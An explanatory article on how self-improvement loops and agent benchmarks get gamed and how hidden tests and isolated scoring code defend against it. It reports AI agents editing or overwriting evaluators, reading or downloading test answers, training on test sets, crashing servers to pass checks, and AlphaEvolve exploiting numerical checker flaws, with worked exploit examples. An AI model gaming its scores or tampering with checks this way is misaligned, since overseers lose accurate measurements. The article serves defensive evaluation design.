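# Hidden Tests and Isolated Scoring Code as Defenses Against Gaming in Self-Improvement Loops

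## The loop, its score and four ways to game it

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to a program or to its own code, scores the changed versions and builds on those that score best. Each version is called a candidate. The evaluator is the code, tests or model that scores the candidates, and it is also called the scoring code when it consists of ordinary code. A loop can go through far more candidates than anyone has time to read, so the score almost entirely determines which ones survive. Gaming means raising the score without making the improvement that the score's author wanted to measure, and a candidate that does this can survive as easily as one that does the task better.

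*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a loop that proposes changes, runs the changed variants on tasks, evaluates the results and keeps a variant for the next round. In an invented example, a folder holds a program, `solver.py`, a scoring program, `evaluate.py`, and 100 tests. Each test consists of a list of whole numbers and a target, and the solver has to pick numbers from the list that add up to the target. A separate file holds one correct selection for each list, kept to confirm that a solution exists. The solver starts from a random guess, improves it step by step and has time for one attempt per list. It solves 40 of the 100 tests and would solve about 40 of any other 100 of the same kind.

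A language-model agent proposes an edit to `solver.py`, and the system runs the edited solver on all 100 lists. For each list, `evaluate.py` checks whether the numbers the solver returned add up to the target. The score is the number of lists for which they do. If the score is at least as high as before, the system keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the earlier file. The agent receives the score, perhaps with some error messages, and proposes the next edit.

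### What the loop may change

In the example, the loop changes a separate program, while the agent that writes the edits stays the same. A loop can also change the agent's scaffold (many researchers say "harness"), the code and prompts around a language model that give it tools, organize its steps and store its memory. Or it can train the model, which changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that revising the scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so a higher score afterward does not show that the model has learned anything. The defenses covered here mostly protect loops that change programs or scaffolds.

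Scaffolds are harder to protect because the editable region (the files or lines that the loop may change) can include the code that runs the loop. Wang and colleagues identify five functions where an edit can do damage: running a variant, evaluating it, selecting among variants, recording results and passing material on to later rounds. In the `solver.py` example, an agent that may edit the whole folder could change the line that compares the new score with the old one, without touching the solver or the scoring code.

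### Four routes to a false gain

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman define a task loophole as a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. By their definition, an AI model cheats when it solves the task through such a loophole and makes the measurement invalid. The definition covers both one-off tests of AI agents and loops. In a loop, at least four kinds of loophole can produce a false gain.

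Evaluator tampering changes the scoring code, its inputs or its reported result. The agent edits `evaluate.py` to print 100 whatever the solver returns, while the solver still solves 40 lists. Such an edit can be small and surrounded by useful ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two lines in a long, mostly harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. CAISI found AI models attempting something similar on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The models edited test files to change the expected outputs or skip failing tests, but none of these attempts worked because the benchmark restores the test files before grading.

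With leakage, the scoring code stays intact, and the solver scores 100 by opening the file of correct selections and returning them. The agent could also read the file itself and copy its contents into `solver.py`. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system in which the agents had file tools and worked in folders that still held the outputs of earlier evaluations. One agent's recorded reasoning explicitly cited the expected answer. Answers can also leak from the internet. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises whose solution is a secret string, CAISI saw GPT-5 download a published walkthrough, search it for the format of the secret string and submit what it found.

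A checker flaw lets intact scoring code give a high score to something the code's author would reject. `evaluate.py` adds up the returned numbers but never checks that they come from the list, so a solver that returns the target itself, as a single number, passes all 100 tests without looking at a list. CAISI's logs contain a similar case from CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific software vulnerability. For some tasks, the proof of success is that the target server stops responding, and GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it went down. Model judges, which are language models whose verdict serves as the score, also have flaws. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes loops in which a judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of those keywords, which broke no rule but added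 no content.

Test-set overfitting is the hardest route to notice because no single step looks wrong. The solver's random guess depends on a seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices. Suppose that any seed has a 40% chance of success on any list, and that the 100 lists all differ in length. The agent adds a table to `solver.py` with one seed for each length, then changes one entry per round. If the new seed fails on a list that the solver had solved, the score drops and the loop discards the edit. If it solves a list that the solver had failed, the loop keeps the edit. After 400 rounds, each entry has had four new seeds. Of the roughly 60 lists unsolved at first, about 60 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 8 remain unsolved, and the reported score is about 92. On 100 new lists of the same lengths, the stored seeds are no better than any others, and the solver again scores about 40.

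Each of these routes has a simple defense. For each one, the table gives the score that `evaluate.py` would report if the folder's author added only that defense and it worked perfectly.

| Route in the example | Read-only `evaluate.py` | Unreadable tests and answers | Checker that also consults the list | 100 new lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering: `evaluate.py` prints 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
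| Leakage: the solver opens the answer file | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Checker flaw: the solver returns the target | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Overfitting: one stored seed per length | 92 | 92 | 92 | about 40 |

New tests expose only the seed table, as the last column shows. An altered `evaluate.py` prints 100 for new lists too, and the trick of returning the target works on any list. A solver that opens the answer file also keeps working if the author puts the new answers in the same place, though one with the old answers copied into its code would fall back to 40. Checker flaws and overfitting can both produce programs that pass tests and fail in use. New tests under the same checker are the practical way to tell them apart, because only a checker flaw carries over to them.

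CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends much the same repairs for real benchmarks: stop agents from editing the files used in scoring, remove material that gives away solutions, patch bugs that allow unintended solutions, and add checks that the agent does not know about. Some of these repairs have drawbacks. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but also from installing software it legitimately needs. So CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and reach a list of approved sites.

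### Intent and blind selection

The definitions of the four routes above deliberately leave out whether the agent means to cheat, because a false score misleads selection either way. NIST holds that the intent that matters for a measurement's validity is the evaluator's. Wang and colleagues likewise decide whether an edit is tampering by comparing the code before and after it, without considering what the model intended.

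None of the four routes strictly requires intent, and the best evidence comes from programs that have none. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, makes random edits to a program and breeds from the versions that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects several of its results. In one experiment, GenProg exploited a checker flaw. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another, random edits led to evaluator tampering. The score measured how far a program's output differed from target files on disk. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and because there was nothing left to compare with, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and all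 its peers.

The same collection includes a case of leakage, in which researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but always alternated the two. The order revealed the answers, so the successful networks ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes overfitting as common in repair programs that rely on tests, and cites an earlier finding that almost all the repairs by GenProg and two similar systems were incorrect.

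Intent makes tampering and leakage more likely. Both usually require a candidate to act on one particular file in one particular way, which random edits seldom do but an agent that can list a folder and read code may do in its first round. Checker flaws and overfitting need little more than many candidates and a rule that keeps the best. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in their classification of the ways a measure fails once people optimize it (Goodhart's law). *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two of its mechanisms that need no opponent. In the regressional mechanism, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. In the extremal mechanism, optimization pushes candidates outside the range where the correlation held. The seed table is a fairly good example of the regressional mechanism, and the empty list of the extremal one. The classification also has a causal mechanism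 and an adversarial one, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reserves the adversarial label for cases in which someone tries to game the measure.

This distinction matters for defenses because a rule in the prompt ("do not edit the tests") can influence an agent that reads prompts, but it does not affect selection. A well-behaved agent will still end up with something like the seed table if it keeps every edit that raises the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about agents trained by trial and error to play the dungeon game NetHack. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the goal of the game. The fault lay in the score, since the agents had no information that anyone objected to this.

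Selection also makes rare exploits matter. Hamin and Edelman report on logs from models up to GPT-5. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, 0.1% (leaked solutions) and 0.2% (exploits of the grader) on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The smaller of these rates barely change the result of a one-off evaluation. But in a loop with 1,000 candidates, an exploit that occurs in 0.3% of them appears about three times, and the loop will select any one of these that earns the top score.

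Later rounds inherit the edits that selection keeps. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit the published runs of five systems and found at least one suspect edit in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, depending on the system. In the two systems with the longest runs, suspect edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The percentages are not rates of false scores, because the audit also counted faults such as missing records and the auditor made mistakes. On edits with known labels, it caught about 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The persistence of early edits is the more telling result, since it shows how long a fault can go unnoticed.

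### Not editable, not readable, not inferable

Calling an evaluator "locked" or "isolated" may mean that the agent cannot edit it, cannot read it, or cannot learn about it from the scores and messages it returns. Each of these requires a separate safeguard.

Making `evaluate.py` read-only does not always protect the evaluation. If `evaluate.py` loads `solver.py` into its own process, the solver's code can replace the comparison in memory without changing the file on disk. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of flaws in agent benchmarks, lists this as isolation failure, in which the agent and evaluator share an environment or even a process. Protection therefore has to extend to the running evaluator, its inputs and the number it reports.

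An agent can still read a file that is read-only. If it reads `evaluate.py`, it can find the flaw without further help, because no line compares the returned numbers with the list. Hiding a file's contents, in turn, does not prevent tampering. The GenProg candidate that deleted the target files did not have to know what was in them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking, accordingly puts rewriting the scoring mechanism in one category, and leaking benchmark data and probing the evaluator's internals in another. The next section describes an experiment that measures how independent tampering and leakage are in practice. Keeping tests unreadable also takes more than a file permission, because the solver has to receive each list to work on it and, unless something prevents it, can copy the list into a log that the agent opens afterwards.

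Permissions don't limit what an agent can learn from the scores. The agent with the seed table never opened a test. It changed one entry, saw the score rise from 40 to 41 and kept the change. Detailed feedback speeds this up. If `evaluate.py` names the lists that failed, the agent can try new seeds for all 60 in the same round, and an error message that prints the correct selection beside the wrong one leaks the answer directly. The author can reveal less by reporting only the total, rounding it or limiting the number of scorings. But a loop needs some score to select by, so any test that guides the search reveals a little each time. How quickly this adds up is a statistical question that organizers of public leaderboards have also had to face.

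Hidden tests, whose content the system cannot read, give weaker protection if their scores guide the search, because the loop can still overfit them. The author can prevent this by running the tests only once, after the search has ended, and sending nothing back to the loop.

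## Locking the scoring code and locking the test data: an experiment with four settings

RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark that Yonas Atinafu and Robin Cohen published in 2026, measures whether locking the scoring code also protects the test data, and vice versa. Each agent does machine-learning engineering. It receives code that trains a model on one part of a dataset, and edits that code to improve a single number, such as the share of correct predictions on the test data, which is another part of the dataset. The benchmark covers two of the four routes to a false gain, evaluator tampering and leakage. Leakage here means that the training code uses the test data or their labels (the correct answers).

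### Telling tampering from leakage

Each attempt, or episode, takes place in a fresh workspace, a folder that holds the training code, the scoring code and the data. The agent acts by submitting patches (edits to files), which the benchmark records. A log records which files the code opens as it runs. The benchmark then compares the number the workspace reports with a trusted metric, which it computes from clean copies outside the workspace.

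Comparing the reported score with the score from an outside copy of `evaluate.py` detects tampering, but detecting leakage requires the log. Suppose the agent in the `solver.py` example edits `evaluate.py` to print 100. The outside copy still gives 40, so the two scores disagree, and the patch record contains the edit. If the solver instead takes its selections from the answer file, the selections are correct, so the outside copy also gives 100. Only the log shows that the solver opened the file.

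The reported and trusted numbers can differ without tampering. Atinafu and Cohen ran control episodes in which the agent did nothing. In workspaces without locks, the two numbers differed in 5.8% of the controls with one language model and 3.3% with the other. The benchmark treats such mismatches as drift and labels them inconclusive. It labeled no control episode as an attack in any setting.

The experiment switches the two locks on and off separately. In the `mutable` setting, the agent may edit every file and the training code may read all the data. `evalhashlock` protects the evaluator with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change when anyone alters the file. `train_deny` leaves the evaluator editable but blocks access to the test data during training. `full_locked` applies both locks.

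### The scripted attacks

Atinafu and Cohen ran 40 episodes on each of three machine-learning tasks, for a total of 120 per language model. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. To find out what an attacker could do in each setting, the researchers wrote scripts that carry out the attacks directly, so the result does not depend on whether a model would generate them.

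| Setting | Scoring code | Test data during training | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | Editable | Readable | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| `evalhashlock` | Locked | Readable | Blocked | Succeeds in every episode |
| `train_deny` | Editable | Locked | Succeeds in every episode | Blocked |
| `full_locked` | Locked | Locked | 0 of 120 per model | 0 of 120 per model |

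Neither lock slowed the attack it was not built for. Training a model on the test labels does not change the scoring code's fingerprint, and an agent banned from reading the test data can still rewrite the line that reports the accuracy.

The episodes show that the locks reliably stop the scripted attacks. Zero successes in 120 independent tries would normally put the true success rate below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence, but that bound does not apply to attacks in general because each script repeats the same known attack. Atinafu and Cohen list other attacks that the settings do not cover, including corrupted training data, manipulation of the metric that leaves the hashes unchanged, and escapes from the operating system's protections.

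### What ordinary agents did

The same experiment included two kinds of ordinary agent that worked on the tasks without an attack script. They tried to tamper with the evaluator in about 50% of episodes. These attempts succeeded in `mutable` and `train_deny`, where the scoring code was editable, but none succeeded in the settings where the evaluator was locked. The log recorded no leakage attempts in any setting.

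The 50% tampering rate that Atinafu and Cohen report is pooled over the two kinds of agent. If both kinds ran equally often, one could have edited the evaluator in every episode and the other in none, or each could have done so in about half of its episodes. The pooled rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a rate of exactly one half makes the first explanation hard to dismiss.

The difference affects how far the 50% figure generalizes. If each episode had a roughly even chance of tampering, 120 episodes give a rate of 50% with a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. If one kind of agent always tampered and the other never did, the 50% reflects the mix of agents that the experimenters chose. With three times as many episodes for the tampering kind as for the other, the same behavior would have produced 75%, and running more episodes of the same two agent designs would not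 improve the estimate. Either way, agents tampered without a script, and the lock stopped the tampering. The figure is a poor guide to how often some other agent would try, and Atinafu and Cohen warn against reading their results as a claim about all language-model agents.

The log shows no leakage attempts by the ordinary agents, but it may be incomplete. It runs inside the process it monitors, so it can miss a file that the code opens through a separate program. Atinafu and Cohen suggest tracing file access at the operating system level instead. With no logged attempts, these episodes also don't test how well `train_deny` would stop an agent that looks for a way around it.

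### The cost in running time

For the ordinary agents, locking the evaluator raised the median running time of an episode by 25 to 31%, depending on the model. The increase was in this range whether or not the test data was also locked. With `train_deny` alone, the running time stayed closer to that of the unlocked setting. Locking the evaluator would slow a loop from 100 scored candidates a day to about 76 to 80.

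In the control episodes, `full_locked` added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the overhead to the integrity checks and the computation of the trusted metric. Those presumably run in the controls too, so it is not clear why the overhead was so much larger for the ordinary agents. Tampering may save time in the unlocked workspace, because code that prints a made-up number can skip the measurement, but this is a guess.

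The percentage overhead probably depends on the size of the job. Checking a hash takes about as long after ten hours of training as after ten seconds. Recomputing the metric can take much longer if the test set is large or the trained model is slow, and that part of the overhead would grow with the task.

### Stronger agents and the test data

TinyLlama and Qwen1.5 are far weaker than the models behind current coding agents, and stronger agents exploit test data. *BAITBENCH* tests seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a loop much like `evalhashlock`. The agent edits a solution file and scores it repeatedly with an evaluator it must not change. The test file contains the correct answers, and the instructions forbid using them except through the evaluator. Two model judges classified 57.1% of runs as gaming on average. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate (20.8%) and Claude Opus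 4.6 the highest (76.1%).

Agents did most of this gaming without opening the answers. In the task with the highest rate, 82.5%, the training and test data contained rows from the same sources (a source could be a customer, for example). An agent could average a source's values in the training data and use the result as its prediction. This worked on the visible test set but failed on a hidden one with new sources. A lock like `train_deny` would not have helped, because the revealing information was in the training data, which the agent has to read. Splitting the data so that no source appears in both sets fixes the problem.

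Another task in *BAITBENCH* produced behavior closer to what the file-access log was meant to detect. Its labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn, and the agents frequently read the test labels and used them to compare models. The judges classified only 16.3% of these runs as gaming, because they counted reading the labels as gaming only if the submitted solution depended on it. Counting prohibited reads would have given a higher figure.

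In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark. In an extended round of tests, five agents were flagged a total of 23 times for contaminated training data. Most often, the agent downloaded the benchmark's test set from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, and trained the model on it. Others put test questions in their training scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the individual test questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures.

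Locking local files does not prevent these downloads, because the test set is also on the internet. It also does not stop an agent from learning from a detailed list of failures if the evaluator returns one. To keep test data out of training, the benchmark has to control network access and feedback as well as access to the local files.

### Moving the evaluator out of reach

Some newer systems apply both locks by default. *MELD* (2026) describes a self-improvement system in which several agents work on research tasks, including image recognition on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its evaluators run outside the agents' workspace, and the agents cannot access the test labels or the protected scoring files. The system restores these files before each validation, so any change that got through would not carry over to the next round. Image and language candidates run without network access.

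In *MELD*'s game-theory tasks, a candidate plays against a programmed opponent that makes random choices, and the candidate's score is its average payoff. If the candidate could read or influence those choices, it could win without improving its strategy or touching a test file. As an extra precaution, the evaluator isolates the opponent's randomness, protects the opponent's files and builds a clean folder each time it scores a candidate.

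*ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, guards against agents that use background processes to keep improving a model after their time has run out or to change files during evaluation. It runs the agent and the scorer in separate containers and ends all the agent's processes before scoring begins. It also compares fingerprints of the submitted files before and after evaluation, and rejects any submission that has changed.

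The scorer still has to run code that the agent wrote. *ReproBAIT* runs it under an account that cannot read the answers and ends any remaining processes before computing the final score. For one protein-design tool, the submitted code first saves its outputs, and a separate trusted process then evaluates them. This prevents the attack in the `solver.py` example, where the solver alters the evaluator in memory and a fingerprint of the file on disk would not detect the change.

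Such separation is easier when the agent works on a program other than its own. An agent that rewrites its own code may also be able to rewrite whatever enforces the locks, unless that enforcement is outside the part it can edit.

### Reading the scoring code over a longer search

RewardHackingAgents measures single episodes, while a loop gives an agent many rounds to use what it has read. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, tested this on a task where the system has to write a program that filters noise out of signals. The scoring code contains a fixed set of test signals. In one condition, the agents could read this code. In the other, they could not read it but still received scores for the programs they submitted, so the hidden tests continued to guide the search.

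Ai and colleagues tested their own system, EvoTrias, with 50 proposals per run, and two versions of CORAL, in which coding agents plan the search themselves. They then scored the resulting programs on new signals from the same families and on new types of signal and noise. The table shows how much higher the score was when the agents could read the scoring code. Most scores were between 0.64 and 0.80.

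| System | Original tests | New signals, same families | New types of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Reading the code raised the score the loop used for selection, but on average about nine tenths of the gain disappeared on new types of signal. An edit lock alone would not have prevented this, because the agents only had to read the file.

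Some of what they read was legitimately useful, because scoring code also explains what the task rewards, and the single-agent version of CORAL kept about half its gain on the new types. Ai and colleagues therefore publish the objective, the constraints and the meaning of the metric, but hide the evaluator. The evidence comes from three runs per condition on one task, and the two small losses could easily be noise. In a related comparison on the same task, the single-agent version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.059 across three runs.

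On a second task, packing 26 circles into a square, access to the scoring code changed the score by less than 1%. This task consists of only one problem, so a program tailored to the test has still done the task, provided the checker accepts only valid packings.

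## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: programs scored by a fixed checker

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve are self-improvement loops in which a language model rewrites programs but cannot edit the scoring code. They search for mathematical objects that can be checked directly, which many open problems ask for. For example, anyone can check that circles packed into a square fit and don't overlap, regardless of how a program found the packing. The scoring code can still be wrong, and most of the gaming that AlphaEvolve's users have described exploited flaws in it.

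### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points in which no three form a line, and the problem is to find how large one can be. In dimension 8, a point is a list of eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all equal or all different.

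Scientific American introduces the problem with the card game Set, which is the four-dimensional version. Each card has a shape, colour, shading and number of symbols, with three possibilities for each, and players look for three cards that form a line. At most 20 of the 81 cards can be laid out without a line.

In FunSearch, the model may rewrite only the function that assigns each point a priority, rather than list the points itself. This function is at most about 20 lines long. The fixed part of the program goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line with two points already there, so even a useless priority function produces a valid but small cap set. The score is the size of the finished set. *Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review article, describes the feedback as coming from small validation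 programs that check whether the cap set is valid and measure its size.

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can check this result without trusting the language model or Google DeepMind. Any two points determine the third point on their line. In dimension 2, for example, the third point for (0, 1) and (1, 1) is (2, 1), which brings both coordinate sums to 3. The 512 points form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, a checker computes the third point and looks it up in the list. The set is valid if none of these third points is in the list. The checker takes a few lines of code and runs in about a second.

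This independent check also makes most kinds of gaming pointless. A priority function that altered the running program could report any score, but the list of points would still have to pass the check. There is no answer file to leak, and a program that works only in dimension 8 still gives a valid result for dimension 8. The check proves that a cap set in that dimension can have at least 512 points, but ruling out a larger one would take a different kind of argument.

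Language models often produce false statements, but Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as a way to use the models for discovery, because the loop builds only on their best ideas. This works as long as the scoring code correctly identifies those ideas.

### AlphaEvolve's editable block and evaluator

AlphaEvolve lets the model rewrite much more code than FunSearch does, hundreds of lines in any programming language. Scoring a candidate can take hours on many processors, whereas FunSearch needed a score within about 20 minutes on one. The editable code sits in a marked part of the file, the EVOLVE-BLOCK, and the code around it should stay unchanged. The user typically supplies the evaluator.

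Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. The paper also describes how the search exploited the scoring code, and often explains how the problem was fixed.

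For most problems, the candidates were search programs. Each one received the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better one. The evaluator scored only the best object that the program returned. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects. Any of these could trigger a flaw in the scoring code, and because the program kept the highest-scoring object, it would keep a false success as readily as a real one.

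### Google's advice on preventing reward hacking

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users on protecting their evaluators. The table lists its main technical measures and, in the last column, a gap that follows from how each one works.

| Advice | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see | Writing a program around a flaw in the code | A flaw that the search finds from the scores alone |
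| Check that the code outside the editable block is unchanged | Editing the fixed code | Changes in memory while the program runs |
| Reject programs that use `os`, `sys`, `eval`, `exec` and similar tools | Reaching other files or the running evaluator | A method that the list does not include |
| Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Scoring well by luck | A lucky choice stored in the program |
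| Look for suspiciously short running times | Storing the answers in the program | A stored answer followed by a delay |
| Validate the winners on held-out data after the experiment | Overfitting the tests used in the search | A checker flaw that also affects the held-out data |

The check on running time makes sense for a program that has to handle new inputs. It wouldn't matter for a cap set, because a stored list of 512 valid points is as good as a computed one.

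Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program gets the same score every time. Without them, the loop tends to keep programs that happened to draw easy tests. Fixed seeds prevent this, but they also give the loop one unchanging set of tests to fit, like the 100 lists in the `solver.py` example.

When a score combines several terms, a candidate may gain more from breaking a rule than it loses through the penalty. Suppose a packing program tries to minimize the side of the outer square plus *w* times the area by which the shapes overlap. If an overlap of 0.01 lets the square's side shrink by 0.05, the invalid packing scores 0.04 better than the valid one when *w* = 1 and 0.05 worse when *w* = 10. Google Cloud also suggests a substantially higher penalty weight and, if that fails, an explicit instruction that such solutions are invalid.

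An infinite penalty would rule out the trade, and Georgiev and colleagues used one for packing squares. But it gives the search no information about which invalid packings are nearly valid, and they found that smoothly varying scores sometimes guided the search better. For packing copies of a shape into a larger one, they used a finite penalty steep enough that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap.

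### Conditions checked only at selected points

A cap set has a finite number of pairs to check. Many of the 67 problems instead involve curves, functions or motions that must meet conditions at infinitely many points, and scoring code often tests only some of these points. The search exploited this, for example where the code tested a condition such as "positive everywhere" only at separate points.

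Testing only a selection of points can let a false claim pass, but only for some kinds of claim. One experiment looked for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture, a statement about polynomials. A counterexample needs just one point in a certain region that lies more than a distance of 1 from each of a finite list of other points. The scoring code tried many points in the region, so it could miss a counterexample, but any it found would be real, apart from rounding errors. A false claim that a function is positive everywhere can pass, since the function can be positive at all 1,000 tested points and negative between them.

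The team's first problem involved a function compared with a shifted copy of itself. The score was the smallest overlap between the two, over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the area under the function:

min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 1 of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x*, divided by (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

Mathematicians had proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

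An irregular function can make an estimate wrong. Suppose the code estimates the area under a function by averaging its values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If the function equals 1 almost everywhere but drops to 0 in a narrow dip around each of these points, the area is close to 1 but the estimate is 0. If the score is computed by dividing by the estimate, slightly shallower dips can make the score arbitrarily large, because they keep the estimate just above 0.

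Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the score of such a function exactly. The area is the sum of the step heights multiplied by the step width. The overlap with the shifted copy changes linearly between consecutive multiples of the step width, so its smallest value is at one of those multiples if the width divides 1 evenly. A finite list of sums therefore covers every shift. On a related problem, a search over step functions lowered the best known upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

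The same difficulty arises in the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the scoring code computed the largest shape that could follow it. If the code checked only separate positions along the path, a shape could cut through the wall while moving from one position to the next.

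The team therefore had the code count only the parts of the shape that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. One way to prove this is to limit how far any point moves between two positions. If no point travels more than 0.001, a point that starts at least 0.001 from the wall cannot cross it on the way. With careful scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best known sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. The team's ordinary estimate for the new shape was 1.84, so requiring a guarantee lowered the reported volume by at most about 0.03.

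### Straight lines between valid points

In another problem, every point that the search submitted was valid, but the scoring code filled in the space between them incorrectly. The problem is to find how few triangles a large network can have when a given share of all pairs of nodes are connected. At a share of 1/2, it can have none, because the nodes can be split into two equal groups with connections only between the groups. At 2/3, at least 2/9 of all triples of nodes must form triangles. The exact minimum for every share is a known curve, which bulges upward between these two points.

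AlphaEvolve had to submit 100 networks. The scoring code plotted each one by its share of neighboring pairs and its share of triangles, connected the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. The search learned to place its points so that the lines cut off the bulges in the curve of the minimum possible triangle share. Halfway between pair shares of 1/2 and 2/3, for example, the straight line gives a triangle share of 1/9, or about 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119, so no network exists on that part of the line.

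To make the task harder, the team told AlphaEvolve only that it had to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what the problem was. AlphaEvolve still found the exploit, which supports the concern that hiding a score's purpose does little against a checker flaw when the score still guides the search.

The repaired code relies on the fact that the minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of neighboring pairs rises, and rises at most three times as fast. From each submitted point, the code draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, then takes the lowest line at each position as the upper bound. Halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, the left point gives a bound of 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and the right point gives 2/9, or about 0.222. The code uses the lower bound, 0.222, which is above the true value of 0.119. Gaps between points now worsen the score, so the search has to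 fill them with real networks. With this scoring, the result converged to the correct curve.

The team noticed the false score because it was better than the known optimum. The ratio in the overlap problem was also recognizably impossible because it exceeded a proven limit. Neither comparison would detect an exploit that produced a modest false improvement on an open problem.

### Distances accepted as equal within a tolerance

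A convex polygon is one without dents. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex (corner) with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve had to look for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at exactly the same distance from it.

Computers usually store distances with rounding errors, so a test for exact equality can fail even when the distances are equal. In the first attempt, the checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the vertices in almost the same place, where the checker could not tell their distances apart. Terence Tao, one of the study's four authors, describes this attempt in his blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (5 November 2025).

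Eight vertices are enough to reproduce the trick. Put four of them in a tiny vertical column on the left and four in a matching column on the right, at a distance of 1. Neighbors within a column are *s* apart, and each column bends outward very slightly so that the polygon has no dents. From the bottom vertex on the left, the distances to the four on the right are almost exactly

1, 1 + *s*²/2, 1 + 2*s*² and 1 + 4.5*s*².

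With *s* = 0.0001, the largest difference is 0.000000045, so a checker with a tolerance of one millionth accepts the four distances as equal. The differences are no larger from any other vertex, so the checker accepts the whole polygon as a counterexample. The search can get past a smaller tolerance by using a smaller *s*, down to the limits of the computer's precision.

The repaired score first scales each polygon so that its largest distance is 1. For each vertex, it finds the four most similar distances to other vertices, measures how far they deviate from their average, and divides that deviation by the square of the polygon's shortest side. In the example, the average is 1 + 1.75*s*², so the worst deviation is 2.75*s*². Dividing by *s*² gives 2.75 however small *s* becomes, so squeezing the columns no longer helps. Dividing by *s* alone would give 2.75*s*, which the search could still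 push toward zero.

The formula published by Georgiev and colleagues defines the error as a ratio between a distance and the average, which equals 1 when the distances are equal. Taken literally, it would give a regular pentagon a lower error than any true counterexample, so the code presumably counts only how far the ratio exceeds 1. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but it found none with four.

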